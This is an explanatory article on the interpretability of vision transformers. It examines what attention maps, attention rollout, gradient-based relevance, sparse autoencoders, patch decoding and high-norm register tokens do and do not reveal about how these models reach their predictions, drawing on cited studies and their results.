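# Testing claims about what the parts of a vision transformer mean and do

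## Vision transformers and four kinds of claim about their parts

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design for image classification. The design is now also used for the image half of systems that connect pictures with language, such as CLIP. Researchers who study the inside of these networks often give a part a meaning, for example that an attention head reads text or that a neuron detects fur. How much evidence such a claim needs depends on exactly what it means, which is often unclear from the wording.

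### From image to prediction

The network first splits the image into non-overlapping patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch is a block of 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colour channels), and a learned linear map turns this block into a vector called a patch token. The network adds a learned vector to each token to encode the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, every token has 768 dimensions.

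The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. The attention block has several heads that run in parallel. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the MLP block. ViT-Base has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons per layer, or 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in all, and a researcher could make a claim about any of them.

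An attention head does two separable jobs, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of language models whose description carries over to ViTs. For each token, the head computes a set of weights over all the tokens, and these weights sum to one. It also multiplies every source token by a matrix that training has fixed, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. What token i contributes to the class token through one head is therefore

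αᵢ W zᵢ

where zᵢ is the vector of token i, αᵢ is the attention weight and W is the head's matrix. An attention map is a picture of the α values alone.

Neither kind of block overwrites the tokens. Each adds its output to what is already there. If X stands for all the tokens together, and one leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors before each block, a layer computes

X′ = X + Attention(X)

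X″ = X′ + MLP(X′)

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Every later layer takes its input from the sum, so any component can in principle affect any component after it. At the end, the class token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added to it. A final linear layer turns that vector into a score for each class.

Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split it into shares by layer, head and patch, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. These shares measure only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing useful to the final class token and still matter a great deal, because heads in layer 9 depend on what it added to the patch tokens.

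The architecture doesn't assign a meaning to any of these vectors. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect the 412th coordinate of a token to stand for anything in particular. The inputs help little, because image patches, unlike words, don't come from a fixed dictionary, as Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *Prisma*, a toolkit for this kind of research. Researchers supply any names for the parts of a ViT, and those names need to be tested.

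### CLIP and sparse autoencoders

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which is a ViT in several versions, and a text encoder. Both end in a linear projection into the same vector space. Each training step scores all N² possible pairings in a batch of N image-text pairs by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

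CLIP can therefore classify images without labelled examples of the task, which is why this use is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate class into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. CLIP assigns the image to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Changing the list of class names gives a different classifier. The shared space is also useful for interpretability. Because the projection is linear, a single head's contribution to the image vector also lies in that space, so researchers can compare it directly with sentences.

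Heads and neurons come with the architecture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a different set of parts, which a researcher learns afterwards from the model's activations, the vectors that the model computes for given inputs. The motive is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, the SAE takes an activation x, such as one patch token at one layer, and computes a much longer list of numbers

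f(x) = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

in which the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W₂ f(x) + b. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in f(x), which drives most of them to zero. Each SAE feature is a column of W₂, a direction in the activation space, and the matching entry of f(x) gives its strength. The SAE thus rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, plus a constant vector and an error term for whatever the reconstruction misses, which *From What to How* (2025) makes explicit. The dictionaries Joseph and colleagues released for CLIP expand 768 dimensions into 49,152 features. Nothing in the training objective gives a feature a name, and many different dictionaries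 can reach a similar loss.

### One sentence, several claims

Suppose a photograph shows a mug with "piano" handwritten on a paper label, and CLIP classifies the photograph as a piano. A researcher finds a head whose attention weights concentrate on the label and writes, "This head reads text in images." That sentence can express any of the first three kinds of claim below, but not the fourth, which is about more than one part.

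| Kind of claim | What it would mean here | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Region: the model relied on this image region | CLIP answered "piano" because of the label that the head attends to | Someone paints over the word, leaves the rest of the photograph alone, and the score for "piano" stays where it was |
| Response: this component responds to concept X | The head's output tracks the presence of writing across many images | The output is the same with and without writing, or barcodes and striped shirts change it just as much |
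| Use: the model uses this component for behaviour Y | CLIP depends on this head when it classifies images by the words in them | The researcher removes the head's contribution and CLIP goes on answering by the written word |
| Circuit: these components together carry out Y | A certain set of heads does the work of turning written words into answers | CLIP still answers by the written word without the set, or no longer does so when the set is all that remains intact |

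Painting over the word may well show that the answer came from the label, but not which component carried the information, because every head in the model received the altered photograph. It also doesn't show which feature of the label mattered, since the label is a white rectangle with dark strokes as well as a word. And the test covers only one photograph, whereas a response claim covers a range of images.

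The usual evidence for a response claim is a gallery of the images on which a component is most active. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Activation to Intervention* that such a gallery can mislead because, when several visual properties regularly occur together, two features can be active on nearly the same images and regions and still represent different things. Writing in photographs comes with signs, packaging and sharp edges, so a head that responded to any of these would produce much the same gallery. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled one CLIP head "Letters" by comparing its output with sentences. This method draws on more than the top few images, but it is still evidence about response.

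A component can respond to a property even if the model does not use that response. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a component represents from information that later computations use. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can recover a property that plays no part in the model's behaviour. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about visualisations. In CLIP, if a head's contribution to the image vector is at right angles to the text vectors of all the candidate classes, it cannot directly change their ranking, even if it reliably signals writing.

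The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose the researcher removes the head and CLIP now answers "mug". The head affected the answer, but it may only have passed along what an earlier head had extracted, or responded to the paper label rather than to the letters. Gu and colleagues observe that a changed prediction does not identify the visual property behind it, and Hu and colleagues accordingly distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. To identify the role, a researcher has to state in advance which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

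Evidence against a use claim can also be inconclusive. After a researcher removes a head, later components can partly make up for the loss. An unchanged answer therefore refutes the claim that CLIP needs the head, but not necessarily the claim that the head contributes when the model is intact.

Redundancy of this kind is one reason to make claims about sets of components. *Dyslexify* (2025), on defending CLIP against misleading written words, defines a circuit as a subset of the model's attention heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the same head covers the written word in one image and misses it in another. With such a division, a set of heads could together read text even if no single head does. Evidence that each head matters is not enough to establish a circuit claim, though, because a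 circuit claim is also about how the parts depend on one another. Other sets may also pass both tests in the table, so it is much easier to defend a claim to have found "a circuit for reading text" than "the circuit".

### Correlation and intervention

Some of this evidence comes from watching the model and some from changing it. Correlational evidence records what goes together while the model runs normally: the head's output is large when there is writing in the image. Interventional evidence comes from altering one thing and observing what follows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply notation from the study of causation to the difference. If h is an activation and y the model's output, correlational evidence concerns

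p(y | h)

the probability of an output given that the activation happens to have a certain value. Interventional evidence concerns

p(y | do(h = h*))

the probability of that output when the researcher sets the activation to h* and lets the rest of the computation run. The two can come apart completely. An earlier layer might detect writing and send the result down two paths, one to the head under study and one to the output. The head's activity would then predict the answer very well, and setting it to another value would change nothing. Stevens and colleagues raise this objection against methods that match activations to human concepts without manipulating them.

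An intervention can test different claims depending on where it is made. Adding a word to a photograph intervenes on the input, and can show that writing causes the head to respond. This supports a response claim more strongly than any gallery does. To learn what the head's response causes in turn, the researcher has to intervene on the head.

Joshi and colleagues add a third level, for counterfactual claims about a single case. The region claim about the mug is one of these, since it is about whether this photograph would have received a different answer without the word. Such claims are easier to test in neural networks than in medicine because a researcher can run the same photograph twice. The result still depends on what the researcher holds fixed in the second run and on what replaces the missing word.

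Interventions also rest on assumptions. Inferring a particular mechanism from the effect of an edit requires assuming, for example, that the edit did not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers on interpretability should state such assumptions and test at least one of them, because a proposed mechanism can score well on an evaluation even if it is only a correlate of the real one. The wording of published claims suggests that this concern is justified. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. The count depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers probably use loosely.

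### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model can be convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model arrived at its output. Suppose a mug has a label that says "mug", and CLIP answers "mug" because of the word. A heatmap that highlights the handle and rim would look right to almost anyone, but it would be unfaithful. A heatmap that highlights the label would be faithful, even though it would look like a mistake.

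Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking people which heatmap they prefer, or comparing heatmaps with what a person would have looked at, measures plausibility. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a vivid graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand a model, whether or not it depicts the model correctly. They ask researchers to state beforehand what result would count against their interpretation of the graphic.

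A heatmap can be tested for faithfulness because it amounts to a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and one can erase those parts and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to pass every such test, since an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may differ between models, tasks and kinds of input. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

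## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

An attention map takes almost no extra computation to make, because the model already computes the weights when it processes an image. This helps explain why researchers so often use these maps as evidence about a ViT. Whether a map is faithful depends on how much of the head's output the weights determine, and on how much of the prediction depends on that head.

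### Weight and contribution

Recall that a head multiplies the transformed value W zᵢ of each token by the attention weight αᵢ. Its output at the class token, as Gandelsman and colleagues write it for CLIP, is the sum over the class token itself and all the patches:

output = Σᵢ αᵢ W zᵢ

To find what token i adds directly to the score of a class, one takes the inner product of its term with the class direction w. In an ordinary classifier, w is that class's row in the final linear layer. Leaving out normalisation again,

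contributionᵢ = αᵢ (w · W zᵢ)

Suppose a head gives patch A a weight of 0.7 and patch B a weight of 0.3. A's transformed value has a projection of 0.1 on the class direction, and B's has a projection of 2.0. Patch A then contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the class score, and patch B contributes 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60. The attention map shows A as more than twice as bright as B, although B contributes more than eight times as much. If A's projection were −2.0 instead, the map would look the same, but its brightest patch would lower the class score by 1.40.

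*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) shows this gap between weight and contribution in BERT, a trained language model with the same 12 layers of 12 heads as ViT-Base. It compares each weight α with the length of the weighted vector, ‖αWz‖. BERT's heads gave large weights to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. But the separator's transformed values were so short that it contributed little, so a map of the weights alone would overstate its role. Across heads and texts, the separator's weight and the length of its value had a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words. A likely reason is that a head's weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere harmless.

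Length is still not the same as contribution to a class, which also depends on the vector's direction.

### What else is missing from a single map

The transformed values are one omission among several.

- A head can concentrate on one patch and add very little to what the residual connection already carries.
- No attention weight records what the MLP blocks do to the tokens.
- Every other head has a map of its own, so someone who looks through them all has a good chance of finding one that fits the story.
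- Later layers decide what becomes of a head's output. Gandelsman and colleagues found that nearly all the direct effect on CLIP's image vector comes from the last four attention layers, so a map from an early layer shows a step whose effect is mostly indirect.
- The class does not enter the calculation. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the map that supposedly explains "dog" is also the map that explains "cat".

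Researchers have tried to correct some of these omissions by calculation. Attention rollout accounts for residual connections and combines attention across layers, and later methods also make the map depend on the class.

### Attention rollout

By the upper layers of a transformer, each token contains information from many others, so attention to a token is no longer attention to the word or patch it came from. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) address this problem with rollout, a method that traces the attention weights back to the input.

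The derivation simplifies a layer drastically. Leave out the MLP block and the value matrices, average the attention weights over the heads, and call the resulting matrix A, in which each row holds the weights from one token. If V stands for all the tokens, a layer with its residual connection computes

V′ = V + AV = (I + A)V

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of I + A sums to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

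Â = 0.5 I + 0.5 A

Rollout for a network of L layers is the product of these matrices, with the last layer on the left:

R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂ Â₁

The entry of R for the class token and patch i is the sum of the weights of all paths from patch i to the class token, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

The example network has a class token, two patches and two layers. The three numbers in each cell are the weights on the class token, patch 1 and patch 2.

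| Row | Attention weights | After adding the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

In layer 2, the class token takes 0.6 of itself and 0.4 of patch 1. Its row of the product is therefore

0.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.4) + 0.4 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.36, 0.20, 0.44)

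The last layer's attention map gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0, but rollout gives patch 1 a score of 0.20 and patch 2 a score of 0.44. Information from patch 2 reaches the class token by two paths. In the first, the class token attends directly to patch 2 in layer 1 (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). In the second, patch 1 attends to patch 2 in layer 1, and the class token attends to patch 1 in layer 2 (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20).

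These figures still give every value vector equal importance. If the value that patch 1 took from patch 2 were almost zero, the true contribution along that path would also be almost zero, but rollout would still count it as 0.20. The even split between the residual connection and attention is also a convention rather than a measurement from the model.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the rankings by raw attention and by rollout. In the final layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared the scores with input gradients, which measure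 how sensitive the output is to each word. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so neither tracked the gradients well. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions.

*SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) applied rollout's multiplication to several other kinds of layer-by-layer score in ViTs and found that multiplying many small numbers can leave a map almost empty. Scores that began in the early layers were also noisy. Adding up scores from the middle layer onwards gave better maps.

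### Making the map depend on the class

Rollout gives one map per image, whatever the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, changed what goes into each layer's matrix. For a chosen class t with score y, they compute

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

and then multiply the matrices for all the layers, as in rollout. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the superscript plus means that negative entries become zero. Two new quantities replace the attention weights.

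The gradient ∇A = ∂y/∂A measures how fast the score y of class t would rise as each attention weight increased. The relevance R comes from a backward pass through the whole network, which starts with a relevance of one for class t and zero for every other class. At each layer, the pass divides each unit's relevance among its inputs, roughly in proportion to what each input contributed, while keeping the total constant. Chefer and colleagues added a normalisation step because the residual connections can otherwise produce very large positive and negative scores that cancel out.

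A follow-up paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), drops the relevance pass and multiplies the gradient by the attention weights. The example of patches A and B shows why this is reasonable. If the class score contains the sum of αᵢ(w · W zᵢ), its derivative with respect to αᵢ is w · W zᵢ, which is 0.1 for A and 2.0 for B. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.07 and 0.60, the contributions that the attention map does not show. In earlier layers, the gradient also includes the effects of all downstream computation, but only as an approximation that holds for small changes. The method also sets negative entries to zero, so a patch that counts against the class looks the same as one that has no effect.

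Chefer and colleagues tested the relevance version on a ViT-Base by masking ImageNet photographs step by step and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. If the map is good, masking the most relevant pixels first should make accuracy fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. The area was 24.0 for the last layer's attention, 20.1 for rollout and 17.0 for their method. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, a larger area was better, and the results were 45.6, 53.1 and 54.2 in the same order. So on photographs with one main object, most of the improvement over raw attention came from rollout, and the class information added a few points at most.

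The class matters more when an image contains objects of more than one class. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compares methods by removing all 196 patches one at a time and scoring each method by the gap between its two curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and three relevance and gradient methods scored 0.34 to 0.38. On VOC photographs containing objects of two classes, rollout fell to 0.15, while the other methods scored between 0.40 and 0.46.

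Part of rollout's weakness may come from averaging the heads rather than from attention itself. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) computed rollout separately for each head, kept only the unusually high values, and then combined the results. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this map did slightly better than plain rollout and about as well as the gradient-and-relevance method when they deleted the highlighted regions. Adding gradients improved the map further. The differences are small compared with the variation between images, but they suggest that attention weights contain more usable information than the standard average preserves.

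### Does attention explain a prediction?

People who present an attention map as an explanation rarely spell out the argument. It needs something like the following steps:

1. The attention weights set the proportions in which a head mixes the tokens.
2. A token with a larger weight therefore contributes more to the output.
3. The token at a position still stands for the word or patch that the model received there.
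4. With different weights, the model would have made a different prediction.
5. So the highlighted words or patches are responsible for the prediction.

Attention weights are, by construction, the proportions in which the values are mixed. They don't reliably show how much each patch contributes when the values differ enough, as they do for patches A and B. The assumption that a token represents its own patch also becomes weaker with depth. In the rollout example, half of the content of patch 1's token had come from patch 2 by the time the class token attended to it. In some ViTs, a few tokens with unusually large norms carry little information about their own patches.

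Researchers have a well-known dispute about whether language models' predictions depend on their attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with a single attention layer on top, on tasks that included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records. They argued that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

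Neither expectation held consistently. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Leaving out one word at a time gave similar results, although gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random, the output often barely changed. Finally, for each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the original while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the original as two distributions can be. In one negative review, moving the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the output practically the same.

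In records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the output, and there a few words probably determine the answer. Agreement with gradients was also much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, in simple networks that do not mix the words before attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing lowers the agreement. A ViT mixes its patches from the first layer on, so in this respect it resembles the networks with lower agreement.

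Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the poor correlations but objected to the substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights directly, separately for each text, so they never showed that any single model would produce the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation does not make the first one false. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which the classifier reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

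They also ran their own tests. When they fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained, performance on the two news tasks hardly changed, so those tasks could not show much about attention either way. They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. They found such models, but the imitation became less accurate if the weights differed from the original as much as the hand-made ones had. They also gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. One of the four datasets, on anaemia, showed no such gap between the original and the imitator.

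These results are good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words, but weaker evidence for a region claim. Because a different network can use the weights, they show which words tend to be informative about the label, but the original network may have relied on something else in a given text. Similarly, Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as a possible source of plausible explanations, but say that the existence of imitators should concern anyone who wants the one faithful account. The dispute is therefore partly about what "explanation" means, and someone who claims that a ViT relied on a certain patch is using the stricter meaning, a faithful account of what the network used.

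### What intervening on heads has added

Later research moved from replacing the attention weights to removing a head's whole contribution, including its values. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this change in work on language models, where researchers found that they could remove most of BERT's heads, one at a time, with little loss in performance. A striking attention pattern therefore does not guarantee that the head matters to the model's performance. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables, directly compares two heads in the same layer with equally concentrated attention. Removing one had a large effect, while removing the other had almost none.

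Concentrated attention is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) examined three families of models that answer questions about images. The correlation between the concentration of attention and the correctness of the answer was 0.001 over 3,090 examples. Masking the top 30% of patches still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so attention can matter to the computation even if its concentration doesn't predict correctness. To judge how much the choice of patches mattered, one would need to know how much accuracy drops when a random 30% are masked.

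Intervening on heads has shown that attention patterns do not always match causal effects, but the results of these interventions need controls as well. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code for the language model GPT-2 that was meant to remove a single head but removed part of every head, because it set part of the attention block's output to zero after the block had mixed its heads. The resulting importance scores had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct removal, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Even a correct removal puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to overwritten weights.

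### What attention maps are good for

An attention map accurately records routing, meaning the proportions in which one head at one layer draws on the tokens. Rollout extends this record over many layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as closer to the model's actual routing than gradient-based maps, but notes that rollout does not distinguish between classes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" and "information flow" to refer only to the rollout matrix, not to what happens to the tokens themselves.

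An attention head multiplies each patch's value by a weight, so a weight near zero means that the head took almost nothing directly from that patch, unless the value was extremely large. A high weight does not similarly show that the head took much from the patch. A patch with a low weight may still have influenced the prediction through another head or another token.

Maps are also a quick source of hypotheses. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) notes that practitioners still widely use attention weights for debugging, and Kadem and Zheng recommend them for generating ideas that an intervention can then test. For the mug labelled "piano", the maps could narrow hundreds of heads down to the few that concentrate on the label. If one of these heads also concentrates on writing in other photographs more often than expected by chance, it is a candidate text-reading head. The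 next step is to multiply its attention weights by the transformed values and check whether the label's contribution through that head points towards "piano".

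## Whether activity at a patch is about that patch

Most pictures of a ViT's internal activity colour each patch of a photograph according to the token at that position. The colour may show how much the class token attends to that token, or how strongly a feature is active there. Anyone who reads such a picture as information about the photograph assumes that a token deep in the network still describes the patch it started from.

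As in the rollout example, attention mixes content from other patches into each token, and over many layers this can outweigh the patch's own content, which the residual connection partly preserves. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) proves a bound for a simplified network that has no MLP blocks, normalisation or learned matrices, and in which the class token keeps a fixed direction. If every patch token gives the class token an attention weight of at least ε in each layer, the largest distance between a patch token and the class token, relative to the class token's length, is multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2 at each layer. With ε = 0.2, at most 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the original relative distance is left after 12 layers.

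In most classifiers, training doesn't require a patch token to keep describing its own patch, because the loss depends only on the final class token. The patch token only has to be useful to later layers.

### High-norm tokens and registers

The best-known failure of the assumption comes from DINOv2, a family of ViTs that learn from images without labels. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, mostly on plain background. The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a final norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, at patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours.

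Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. The probes identified the patch's position for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens, and they also reconstructed the patch's pixels less well from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were more useful, however, for identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph. Accuracy was 79.1% with a single high-norm token, compared with 17.1% with an ordinary patch token and 87.3% with the class token. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the network discards the content of a redundant patch and reuses its token to store information about the whole image.

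This suggested giving the network somewhere else to store the information. Darcet and colleagues retrained models with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, whose final values nobody uses. The high-norm patch tokens and the bright spots in the attention maps disappeared. ImageNet accuracy for a large DINOv2 rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that finds objects from patch features located them correctly in 55.4% of one set of photographs, up from 35.3%. For OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the same measure fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

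Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the probes on more models. High-norm tokens carried more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens in every standard ViT that clearly had them. The loss of position information was less general. In the largest DINOv2, a probe correctly predicted the position of 45.5% of ordinary tokens and 7.6% of high-norm ones, but in OpenCLIP-B the figures were 6.8% and 8.2%. Small models can also have high-norm tokens, although Darcet and colleagues had found them only in the larger versions of DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2-L at tokens with ordinary norms, so checking the norms is not enough to show that a map is reliable.

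Probes show only that information is recoverable, but later researchers intervened on the tokens. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the large norms in an OpenCLIP model to about ten MLP neurons. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, a high-norm token appeared at that position. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere cut ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, but moving their activity to an added blank token left accuracy unchanged. The network evidently needs these activations, though not at any particular patch.

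Jiang and colleagues also moved the high-norm tokens onto misleading words in photographs. The share of photographs that CLIP classified according to the word fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as when they masked the word's pixels. This is good evidence that a patch's content stops mattering when a high-norm token takes its place, at least when researchers put the token there.

Ma and colleagues looked for an earlier cause in DINOv2-L. The affected background patches first gave unusually high attention to the class token, around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. To test whether the early attention caused the later changes, they capped how much attention any patch could give to the class token.

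| Cap on attention from patches to the class token | Average norm of affected patches | Class token's attention to them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 0.139 |
| 0 (blocked) | 124 | 0.115 |

Completely blocking this attention reduced the norms of the high-norm tokens by 76% and those of other patches by no more than 10%. The steady response to the cap is strong evidence that mixing with the class token helps produce the high-norm tokens. It is probably not the whole cause, because even with the attention blocked, the affected tokens had more than twice the norm of ordinary ones.

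### What a clean attention map can hide

Registers remove the bright spots, but the information that had collected there remains in the network, in tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested how much the remaining map explains. They let the class token in the last layer of DINOv2 attend only to patches, or only to registers, and compared each result with the normal attention output. For the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the similarities between images almost perfectly, but for the giant model, the registers alone came closer. In one example, the patches' part of the output was nearly orthogonal to the whole output (a cosine similarity of −0.009), so the clean map showed almost nothing of what the class token had received in that layer.

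Cleaner attention maps do not clearly outline objects better. When Jiang and colleagues turned DINOv2's attention maps into object outlines, the version trained with registers classified more pixels correctly than the original (91.4% against 87.6%), but its outlines overlapped less with the true ones (33.9% of their combined area against 38.3%).

High norms seem to be only one symptom of misplaced information. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token, by cosine similarity, lay inside a box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a supervised ViT and in 41.5% for one with registers. The rate was 68.4% for a ResNet, a convolutional network, using an averaged image vector in place of a class token.

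Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the photographs. Accuracy did not fall when they removed the half of the patches whose tokens most resembled the class token, but it fell sharply when they removed the least similar patches. The tokens most similar to the network's summary of the image are therefore often not at the patches that classification depends on. Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into the background. To support this, they trained a small ViT whose attention could reach only nearby patches. The most similar patch fell inside the box in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

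### Decoding a class from each patch

Patch decoding treats a token from inside the network as if it were the final class token. In a classifier, one applies the final normalisation and linear layer to each patch token and records the score for the image's class. In CLIP, one projects each patch token into the shared space and computes its cosine similarity with a sentence such as "a photo of a cat". This produces a map of scores without gradients or extra training.

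The technique comes from research on language models, whose output layer can normally decode any final-layer token. In most ViT classifiers, training applies the output layer only to the class token, so nothing in training makes a patch token's score mean "the object is here", although people commonly read it that way.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, measured how often this reading holds, using photographs with known object outlines. For each photograph, they averaged the scores of the patches on the object (S_obj) and of the patches on the background (S_bg). They then computed

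A = share of photographs in which S_obj > S_bg

They call a model aligned if A is at least two thirds and inverted if A is below one third. For most models they decoded the next-to-last layer, because the training loss does not depend on the last layer's patch tokens.

| Model | A | Classification accuracy on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (standard classifier) | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
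| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimiser (SAM) | 6.4% | 92.4% |
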